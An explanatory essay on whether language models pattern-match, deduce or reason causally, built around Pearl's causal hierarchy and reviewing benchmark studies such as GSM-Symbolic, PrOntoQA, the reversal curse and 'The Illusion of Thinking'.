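# Pattern-matching, logical inference and causal inference in language models, and Pearl's causal hierarchy

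## Three kinds of inference and the dispute over language models

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast body of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. People disagree about how it arrives at its answers. Some think it only matches patterns in the text it learned from. Others think it draws logical conclusions, or has some grasp of cause and effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has made part of this question precise with a hierarchy of three kinds of question: what we observe, what would happen if we acted, and what would have happened had things gone differently.

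The needle of a barometer falls when air pressure drops, and a storm often follows. A sailor, a hotel guest and a meteorologist who see the needle fall may all expect a storm, but each uses a different kind of inference. The sailor expects it because falling needles and storms have gone together for years. The guest has never seen a barometer, but a card on the wall reads "if the needle falls below the red mark, a storm will come", and the needle is below the red mark. The meteorologist knows that low pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm.

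The next morning a child opens the case and pushes the needle down. The sailor, who sees only the dial, expects a storm again. The guest, who follows the card exactly, does too. The meteorologist has been told that the child moved the needle and sees no reason to expect a storm, because the needle doesn't affect the weather.

The sailor is *pattern-matching*, which means answering based on similarity to patterns encountered before. The similarity can be in sentence structure alone. For example, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, count it as pattern-matching when a model turns "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair".

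The guest uses *logical inference*, or deduction, which derives conclusions that must be true if the premises are. The deduction is valid, but the card is false when someone pushes the needle. Papineau (1978), discussing what philosophers call the problem of the barometer, states the regularity with the condition that the instrument "hasn't been fiddled with". If the card included those words, the guest could no longer deduce from the pushed needle that a storm is coming.

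*Causal inference* means working out what an action would change, or what would have happened had something been different. The meteorologist can do both, and can say that yesterday's storm would have come even without the barometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys an old philosophical idea that causes are means of manipulating their effects. In principle, someone could change the weather by changing the air pressure, but not by moving the barometer's needle.

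### Correlation, confounders and world models

Suppose the sailor's log covers 100 days. The needle fell on 20 of them, and storms followed 16 of those falls. The other 80 days had 4 storms. The *conditional probability* of a storm given a fall, written P(storm | fall), is the share of falls followed by a storm, which is 16/20, or 0.8. Without a fall, the probability is 4/80, or 0.05. Two events *correlate* when learning of one changes the probability of the other, as it does here.

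The same log gives the same figures in reverse. Of the 20 storm days, 16 had a falling needle, so P(fall | storm) is also 0.8, and P(fall | no storm) is 0.05. The figures match exactly because of the numbers chosen, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) states that, in general, if one event raises the probability of another, the second also raises the probability of the first. We therefore cannot determine from correlation alone which event is the cause, or whether either is. Here, air pressure is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things correlate even if neither affects the other. Once we know that the pressure has dropped, the needle provides no further information about the storm. A longer log would make the sailor's percentages more precise, but it still wouldn't include any days when somebody pushed the needle.

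Unlike the sailor, the meteorologist has a *world model*, a representation of how part of the world is arranged or behaves that can be used to work out answers to new questions. Definitions vary. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, start with a modest one, which requires that the representation mirror the structure of its subject and that the system's success depend on that mirroring. They note that many cognitive scientists also require that the system be able to run the model "offline" to simulate futures, infer hidden causes and consider alternatives. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes causality part of the definition, describing compressed models that a mind can simulate and that capture causal structure. People who use different definitions can therefore agree on every experimental result and still disagree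 about whether a language model has a world model.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple numerical units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives stretches of text and estimates the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then nudges the weights so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. This is *next-token prediction*, and what the network estimates is itself a conditional probability:

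P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given "To be or not to", a trained network should put most of the probability on "be". To write a longer passage, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. According to Millière and Buckner, pretraining often uses trillions of words from websites, books and code, and produces a "base model" that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

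Later training changes that. Developers first train the base model further on examples of requests with good answers. They then use people's rankings of its responses to favour helpful and honest ones, commonly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The most advanced models are then trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each written step becomes input for the next, so the model can solve problems with many dependent steps that it could not solve in a single pass through the network.

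A language model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer than it appears to be. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right, and in which models even did better after training on nonsensical steps. A clear causal explanation therefore does not prove that the model used it to reach the answer.

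Developers also connect models to tools such as search engines, databases and programs that run code. A model that passes a calculation to a statistics package may correctly answer a question that the network alone would have got wrong. The answer is then evidence of what the combined system can infer, rather than the language model alone.

Researchers usually measure these kinds of inference with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark is much less useful after *contamination*, when its questions or close copies of them appear in the training data, because a model can then recall answers it was supposed to work out. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by writing cause-and-effect questions from news published after 1 January 2024, later than the training data of the four models they tested.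 All four did markedly worse on these questions than on older benchmarks. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest, scored below 70 percent on the harder version, and Llama 2 got about half right.

The researchers concluded that the models mostly retrieve causal facts they have already seen. That may be correct for those models, which are now several generations old, but the comparison alone doesn't establish it. The harder version also contained deliberately misleading causal claims, so its questions were more difficult as well as newer. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) also point out in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* that a model may find the right option in a multiple-choice test through a superficial cue. Test scores can overstate a model's ability, or understate it when something incidental, such as an odd format, gets in the way.

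### Does predicting text confine a model to association?

Sceptics argue that a model trained to predict text learns which words go together, and so is in the same position as the sailor, however long the log. Pearl and Mackenzie gave a similar reason in *The Book of Why* (2018) for placing the machine-learning systems of their day on the lowest of Pearl's three rungs.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that a current language model answers the question of who first walked on the Moon by producing the words that most often complete such a sentence, without consulting any record of the landing. When asked to think step by step, it writes the sort of steps people write, because in the training text those steps tend to precede correct answers. People put their reasoning into what they write, so a good enough imitation of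 the writing will look reasoned. On this account, a model can propose a plausible explanation of a wet lawn or a missing laptop, but it cannot check that explanation against the world unless someone attaches another system that can.

Chi and colleagues also argue that word order can differ from causal order. A model predicts each token from the ones before it, but a sentence such as "the school closed because of the rain" puts the effect first. This is true, but it only weakly supports the sceptic's position, since a network can also learn how "because" relates word order to causal order.

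Opponents reply that the sceptic confuses how a system was made with what it does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model trained to reduce its errors in predicting tokens does nothing but predict tokens, and therefore cannot reason. This argument ignores the later stages of training and treats the learning objective as a full description of what the model learned. The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same point in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* by comparing training to evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction, although a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Alexander adds that the best way to predict what a tiger will do next is to know about tigers, so pressure to predict can build a world model.

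Predicting text well may require a model of causes. For example, a story might contain the line "The boy pushed the needle down to STORM and ran outside to look. The sky was". A network that had learned only the correlation between barometer needles and storms would favour "black". A network that distinguished a needle that someone pushed from one that fell on its own would give more weight to "blue", and would make fewer errors over many such stories. *Quick thoughts on language models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases its case on the causal information in text, which it says is plentiful because people write about what they did and what came of it.

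The example also shows why the dispute is hard to settle from answers alone. A network might reach "blue" through something like the meteorologist's model, or because it was trained on many stories about pranks that fail. Both sides accept the same account of the training task, but they disagree about whether that task limits what the network ends up computing. To test this, researchers need questions where the familiar association points to the wrong answer, or a way to look inside the network. The redescription fallacy is a real error, so the training objective alone cannot prove the sceptic right, but pointing out the fallacy does not show that any particular model has learned causes.

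A single verdict on all language models may be the wrong goal. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reject the view that models rely only on superficial statistics, but think that memorised fragments and shallow rules of thumb coexist with more general mechanisms in the same network. They would ask which mechanism handles a given task. Some sceptics have also changed their views. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin no longer stands by a 2023 essay expressing doubt that machine-learning models were on course for what makes human intelligence distinctive.

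If mistakes on simple causal problems prove that a language model lacks causal understanding, they prove the same of many people, so people are a less secure standard than the dispute tends to assume. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday problems about causes and positions, each with two ways to fill a blank. Nearly everyone knows that soup on the stove gets warmer when Ali turns on the stove. If the soup is on the table instead, the better answer is "colder", but both people and models often missed it. People averaged 71 percent, while two of the strongest models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, scored 87 and 90 percent. However, these two models' errors resembled human errors less than those of some weaker models did. A second group of participants tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same problem again,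 so inattention doesn't fully explain the mistakes.

### A grading put together from several places

No single theory seems to underlie the ranking that puts pattern-matching lowest, logical inference in the middle and causal inference highest. The lowest level comes largely from informal argument about AI, where, as *Against LLM Reductionism* recounts, critics call models mere pattern-matchers, "stochastic parrots" or giant look-up tables. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) drew a related contrast between recognising patterns and building models that explain, but gave logic no separate place. The exact account of causal questions comes from Pearl.

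Researchers who classify reasoning tend to put the different kinds at the same level. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) lists deductive, causal, inductive, probabilistic and analogical reasoning as parallel skills. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) sorts tasks by the main type of reasoning they need, with separate labels for deduction, causal reasoning, and mere retrieval or pattern recognition. Published schemes that do have tiers divide reasoning differently. Beckmann and Queloz's tiers run from grasping concepts, through tracking facts, to finding the principles that unify them. Chi and colleagues separate recalling known causal facts from deducing new ones.

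The three kinds of inference also do not match Pearl's three rungs one to one. The rungs (association, intervention and counterfactual) classify questions, while the kinds of inference are ways of reaching an answer. Whether a storm will come if the child pushes the needle is a question about an intervention, however it is answered. A model trained on philosophy papers about barometers can answer it correctly by pattern-matching. The hotel guest could answer it by deduction if the card said that storms depend on air pressure and that pushing the needle does not change air pressure. Logical inference has no rung of its own and can use premises about any of them, while causal inference covers both intervention and counterfactual.

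The meaning of "intervention" also varies between literatures. Zhao and colleagues use it for any action introduced into a written situation, and warn that this differs from the classical sense, in which an intervention manipulates the process that generates the data. A benchmark may therefore be named after one of Pearl's rungs but contain questions that a reader could answer from everyday knowledge, such as knowledge of cooking.

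## What pattern-matching means and how it is tested

People who say that a language model only matches patterns may mean any of three things. The simplest is *recall*, in which a model reproduces text stored during training, as when it completes "To be or not to". *Interpolation* means answering a new question by blending the answers to similar old ones. For example, a model trained on many word problems about apples and oranges may solve one about pears this way. In *structure-matching*, a model recognises an abstract structure in content that was not in its training data.

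Structure-matching is hard to distinguish from inference. Suppose the card in the hotel read "if the zawk falls below the glorked mark, a dwush will come", and the zawk is below the glorked mark. A system trained on thousands of passages of the form "if A, then B; A; so B" can fit the new words into the slots and answer that a dwush will come. A logician also recognises the form and fills the slots. If the system also concluded from the arrival of a dwush that the zawk must have fallen, which doesn't follow, the error might reveal that it was only matching structure. But a system with more precise patterns would avoid that mistake too.

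### Making sense of nonsense

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas provide striking examples of structure-matching. They replaced most or all of the nouns, verbs and other content words in English passages with random pronounceable strings. They kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "if", and endings such as "-ing" and "-ed". Then they asked models to translate the result into ordinary English.

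Recall could explain some of the results. Models can identify Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" from a stanza in which nearly every word is blank, because the few remaining words are distinctive. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also restored most of a passage about federal law overriding state law. The passage came from a published paper and may have been in Gemini's training data. However, the original discussed hearing-aid labels and Gemini wrote about cigarette warnings, so it probably reconstructed the text rather than retrieving it.

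To rule out recall, the researchers used posts that had appeared online only hours or days before. In a sports story, Gemini turned "he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "he had 88 receptions for 884 yards", which was exactly right. But it named the wrong teams and changed years of "relative mediocrity" into years of "steady growth", which reversed the writer's point. Another post asked whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated it as a question about eating MSG in the United States. When the researchers restored only the word "Netherlands", o3 translated it as a question about Dutch smoked beef.

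Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern-matching is a key ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it. They argue that human thought also works largely by pattern-matching. For example, nearly all adults can define an even number, but they often mistake numbers like 798 for odd ones. On this view, people reason rigorously by extending their pattern-matching with tools such as numerals, diagrams and language.

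The fresh posts are good evidence against the idea that a model is a store of strings or a kind of search engine, but weaker evidence about inference. The researchers have so far described only a few examples in detail, and the sports story kept its numbers, which helped identify the subject as American football. A translation can also reverse the argument even when every sentence sounds right, as the one about "steady growth" did.

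### Changing a problem without changing its logic

Researchers usually test for pattern-matching with a *perturbation test*. They take a problem that a model can solve and change it without changing the reasoning it requires. They may change surface details, such as the names, numbers or wording, or a convention, such as the number base. The rationale, given in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), is that a model that truly understands the concepts should cope with changes to the surface. New wording prevents a model from recalling the original answer. A new convention is a harder test because it makes the familiar answer wrong.

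Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the conventions of 11 tasks. They called the altered versions "counterfactual", but these are tasks with unusual rules, not counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. One task was addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at nine. In base 10, 35 + 46 is 81. In base 9, 5 + 6 makes one nine with 2 left over, so we write 2 and carry 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 is 8, so the answer is 82.

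When prompted to reason step by step, OpenAI's GPT-4 got 98.2 percent of two-digit sums right in base 10, but only 38.6 percent in base 9. It mostly interpreted the instruction correctly, since it gave the correct next number in base 9 about 90 percent of the time. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. This suggests that familiarity with a base mattered more than its closeness to 10. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a chess opening was legal fell from 87.8 percent to 53.6 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the knights and bishops swapped starting places. Its accuracy on a deduction test fell from 98.8 to 82.7 percent when the premises contradicted common sense.

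Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model. Models that did well on the ordinary tasks also tended to do well on the altered ones. After 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4 percent. The examples could not have supplied the answers to all the other sums it got right, so it must have used some more general ability. Base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average than base-10 sums and may be harder in themselves, but that could hardly account for a 60-point drop in accuracy.

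### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known perturbation test is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), from a team at Apple. It turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Most did worse on the new versions. Accuracy fell from 87 to 79.1 percent for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, but only from 95 to 94.9 percent for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did.

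The drops were much larger when the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With clauses like this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.1 percent and o1-preview's from 92.7 to 77.4 percent. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were trying to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

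Critics have challenged both results. In the 2025 blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova and colleagues argued that several of the drops could be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues agreed that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. In their view, a solver who understands a question should answer every renamed version of it correctly, so any variation is a bad sign. That standard is demanding, since a pupil who makes one careless slip in 50 similar problems probably still understands them.

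Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions of the questions also tended to contain larger numbers, and once they allowed for this, the effect disappeared in about half of the eight. The only explanation they found for Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B was reliance on learnt patterns. Their study covered only small models with freely available weights, so it provides little evidence about the strongest ones.

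The irrelevant clauses raise a different problem, because a reader might reasonably assume that every detail matters. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new version of this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, and GPT-5.5 removed any whose extra clause might plausibly affect the answer. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study across all 945 questions, but only by between 0 and 2 points on the 117 that remained after the check, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

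GPT-4o had done badly in the original test and was essentially the same model in this one, so its recovery was due to the better questions rather than progress in AI. However, 117 questions is a small sample. A second model given the same check would have kept about three times as many, although the drop vanished with its selection too. Ambiguity also doesn't explain every mistake in the original study. One problem said that prices were 10 percent lower last year and asked what Liam should pay now, but o1-preview calculated last year's bill.

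### How newer models do

Planning problems are a harder test, because a single wrong step can ruin a long solution. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new problems, such as moving packages between cities by truck, and used a program to check every plan. They then replaced the name of every object, property and action with a random string. The table shows how many problems each model solved.

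| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The best conventional planning program, which is unaffected by names, solved 234 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many when the names were meaningless, although it wrote much more reasoning than it did for the ordinary versions.

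Gemini's written reasoning also shows how structure-matching can help. It often recognised four of the eight problem types from their structure alone. For example, it identified Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, although every name had changed, and may then have drawn on what it had learned about Sokoban in training. But recognising a familiar puzzle can't be the whole explanation, because in the four types it never identified, it still solved 134 problems, compared with 141 before the names changed.

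Language models still make some mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 simple problems, many of them about pictures, and each problem has four versions with the same logic. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, compared with 90.8 percent for human raters. When a problem counted as solved only if a model answered all four versions correctly four times each, the average for those five models fell to 85.8 percent.

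That drop is less serious than it sounds. A model that was right 97 percent of the time and made mistakes at random would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61 percent of the time. The actual drop is smaller, so the mistakes must cluster on particular problems. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Problems of visual perception produced 73 percent of the wrong answers, so the best models still have odd weak spots, but mostly in perception rather than logic.

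### Do strange mistakes show that a world model is missing?

In 2022, before any of these tests, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about what such failures mean. Marcus had published lists of simple prompts to which GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave absurd answers. GPT-3 correctly answered many of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed, but Marcus attributed this to more data about how people use words and said the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", remained. He offered to bet that if GPT-4 was the same kind of system with more data, a day of testing would reveal plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

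Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, declined the bet because he also expected such failures, but he denied that they prove a world model is missing. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. He argued that young children reason less well than adults even though they have all the same parts of the brain, and that adults make similar mistakes when they are dreaming or not concentrating. Alexander suggested that pattern-matching becomes a world model when it is deep enough, so that a world model isn't a separate faculty, though he thought this only about 50 percent likely to be right.

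He also cited interviews by the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. When Luria asked what colour the bears there were, the man replied that he did not talk about what he had not seen. The man may have followed the argument but refused to rely on hearsay, which weakens the example.

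Testing one child also provides little evidence, but the mistakes that Studdiford and Lupyan found in adults support Alexander's main point. These mistakes don't show that GPT-3 had a world model, because two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons.

The comparison with inattentive people can also be tested, because such people usually do better when they concentrate. Language models have improved in a similar way. GPT-4.1 solved none of the renamed planning problems, while GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, solved 152. This supports Alexander's expectation of rapid progress but doesn't refute Marcus, whose bet was about a model with more data, not a new kind of training.

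### The training task and the learned algorithm

Marcus's explanation of GPT-3's progress assumes that a system trained to predict words can only get better at matching them, which is a form of the redescription fallacy. For example, a network trained on text full of sums of two two-digit numbers could store the answers to all 8,100 of them, or it could learn to add each column and carry. Both methods give the same predictions for these sums, so we can't tell from the training task which one the network has learned.

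Longer sums can help show whether a model is looking up answers or has a general grasp of addition. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 83.4 percent of four-digit sums right in base 10, but only 14.6 percent in base 9. There are 81 million four-digit sums in base 10, far more than its training text is likely to have contained, so it was probably not looking up whole answers. It seems to have learned a method of adding that worked well in base 10 but transferred poorly to other bases, which falls short of a general grasp of addition.

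*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude tracks how far along the line it is by representing its position as a point on a spiral in six dimensions. It then effectively rotates the spiral to compare that position with the length of the line. This shows that training a network to predict the next token can teach it to measure and compare lengths, not just to associate words.

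### The sceptic's best answer

A sceptic can accept all this and still point to the drops in scores. The validity of a deduction doesn't depend on the names in it, so changing them shouldn't lower the score of a system that reasons purely by logic. If a system relies on shallow matching, its score should fall a lot, especially when the new words suggest something misleading.

Several recent results fit this prediction. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested models on the rules of 35 games. Replacing the terms in the rules caused only a mild drop in performance overall, but real words with unrelated meanings did more harm than random strings. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) describes a method that searches for the most confusing names. These names cut the planning success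 of DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini by about 70 percent.

Facts that contradict what a model has learned can also lower its accuracy. In *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), researchers altered facts in tables and asked questions about the tables. GPT-5.4-Mini made no mistakes when it only had to look up one entry. On the hardest questions, which required combining several entries, its accuracy fell from 77 percent with the true facts to 58 percent with the altered ones.

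These drops are good evidence that familiar words and facts influence how models reason, but they don't show that models only match surface patterns. GPT-5.4-Mini still answered more than half of the hardest altered questions correctly, and it could not have done so by recalling the true facts.

A model whose performance doesn't drop when researchers change the names in a problem isn't necessarily reasoning by logic. It may be matching the problem's structure to a familiar one, as Gemini did when it recognised Sokoban despite the changed names. To separate structure-matching from inference, researchers would need problems whose structure and wording are both new to the model, and they can rarely be sure what its training data included.

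## Logical inference in language models

An argument is *valid* when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. "All mammals lay eggs, and whales are mammals, so whales lay eggs" is valid, even though the first premise and the conclusion are false. An argument is *sound* when it is valid and all its premises are true. The hotel guest's argument about the storm is always valid, but it isn't sound on the morning when the child pushes the needle.

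A longer argument needs a *derivation*, a sequence of lines in which each line is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The guest uses *modus ponens*, the rule that "B" follows from "if A, then B" and "A". Applying it twice to "Fae is a cat", "all cats are carnivores" and "all carnivores are mammals" gives "Fae is a mammal".

An argument's validity depends only on its form. If we replace whales with bicycles and egg-laying with singing throughout a valid argument, it stays valid. A reasoner who accepts an argument about one subject but rejects an argument of the same form about another must be responding to something besides form, and so isn't purely deductive. Perturbation tests apply this principle by changing the names in a problem. Psychologists had long applied it by changing how believable the conclusion is.

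### Belief bias in people and models

Many people agree that if all students read and some people who read also write essays, then some students must write essays. They are much less likely to agree that if all students read and some people who read are professors, then some students must be professors. Both arguments have the same form and are invalid, because the readers who write essays, or who are professors, might not include any students. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) uses this pair to illustrate *belief bias*. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 percent of the time.

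Lampinen and colleagues tested people and five models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2, on logical arguments. They wrote new arguments so that the models could not recall them from psychology papers. All five models were more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones. Like people, they mostly erred by accepting invalid arguments because the conclusions were believable. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 relied largely on the believability of the conclusion. GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models recognised most of the valid arguments, but also accepted some invalid ones.

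The researchers also used a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, we must turn over the D and the 7, since only a D without a 3 would break it. Most people choose the D and the 3. People do better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show drinks and ages. The models also did better with realistic rules, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of them. The models were generally more accurate than the human participants.

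The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". Belief had no significant effect on accuracy in this task for either people or models, so the bias seems to matter most when the logic is hard. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the bias may arise because models copy the mistakes in human writing, or because they learn that believable statements are usually the better guess, since most of the text they must predict is believable.

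The results show that these models didn't reason purely by deduction, but by the same standard most people don't either. Later models are more accurate, but the tests with altered facts showed that content still affects them.

### Deduction over invented categories

A model that reaches the right answer may still have reasoned badly, especially when the only options are "true" and "false". *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a test that checks the reasoning itself. Each problem lists facts about a chain of categories and asks whether a statement about one individual is true. Most versions used invented categories, such as "wumpus", so that models had no relevant knowledge to use. The proofs took one, three or five steps, all using modus ponens. After eight worked examples, the model wrote out its reasoning, and a program translated each sentence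 into logic and checked whether it followed.

The researchers tested several versions of GPT-3, and only the strongest did better than chance. On five-step problems with invented categories, 93.2 percent of that model's steps were strictly valid and 5.9 percent were invalid. Its main weakness was choosing which valid step to take. Suppose the question is whether Fae is herbivorous, and the model has worked out that Fae is a carnivore. The next useful premise is that no carnivore is herbivorous. The model might instead use the premise that carnivores are mammals, correctly conclude that Fae is a mammal, and go on to infer that Fae is a vertebrate, without ever answering the question.

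The model's accuracy on five-step problems fell to chance when the facts appeared in the reverse order of the proof steps. Five-step problems were no harder than three-step ones when the categories were real and the facts true, because the model could skip steps by using facts it had learned in training.

In 2022, the best of these models could usually make a single deduction but struggled to plan a proof. Newer models plan far better, as their results on the renamed planning problems showed. One likely reason is that they write much longer reasoning, so they can abandon an approach that fails and try another.

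### The reversal curse

If Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, then the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Few deductions are simpler, but Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" could not answer questions that required "B is A".

The researchers invented dozens of facts about fictitious people, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", and trained GPT-3 further on 30 different wordings of each. Some facts always gave the description before the name, as this one does. For these, the model supplied the right name 96.7 percent of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when given the name. When training had put the name first and the question gave the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than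 a random one.

The researchers found a similar asymmetry with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could answer who Tom Cruise's mother is (Mary Lee Pfeiffer), but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. There is probably much more text that names Tom Cruise first and then his mother than the reverse.

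The reversal curse is mostly a failure of memory rather than logic. GPT-4 easily inferred "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt, but when the premise was only stored from training, a question about B did not lead the model to retrieve it. People have a milder version of the same problem. For example, they find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards.

The reversal curse also depends on how developers train a model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which learned only to predict the next token, with GLM, which had a different training objective. It reports accuracy of about 80 percent for GLM on one reversal task and 0 percent for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text with its word order reversed, keeping names intact.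 These models did far better on reversed questions. A model that reasons at length might also work around the problem without new training, by listing well-known actors and recalling the mother of each.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a team at Apple that included some of the GSM-Symbolic researchers argued that even models trained to reason break down on long problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and other models on four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The models had to list every move,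 and a program checked the list.

Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time, but nearly all its eight-disk solutions were wrong. As each puzzle was made harder, every model's accuracy eventually fell to about zero. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them a step-by-step method for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

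Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the models had scored zero on versions that could not be solved. Lawsen also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions would not fit within the models' output limits, and that models sometimes stopped early on purpose, as when one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in most trials, though the number of trials was small.

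Lawsen was right that some River Crossing cases were impossible, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them from a revised version. They noted that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Lawsen's argument about output limits is weaker. By Lawsen's own corrected estimate, models would run out of space at 12 or 13 disks, but most collapsed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues also found that at eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. The 15-disk program isn't conclusive either, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models may have remembered the answer.

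A small, constant risk of error on each move cannot explain the collapse either. A model that solved 95 percent of five-disk puzzles would, at the same error rate per move, still solve about two-thirds of eight-disk puzzles. Claude did much worse than that, so its error rate per move must have risen as the number of disks grew.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which made output limits irrelevant, but the model still began to struggle at about eight disks. It reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four, a capacity that makes the puzzle much easier. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

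The experiments therefore show that 2025 models could not reliably carry out hundreds of dependent steps in writing, but not that the models were incapable of deduction. Many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves without disks in front of them.

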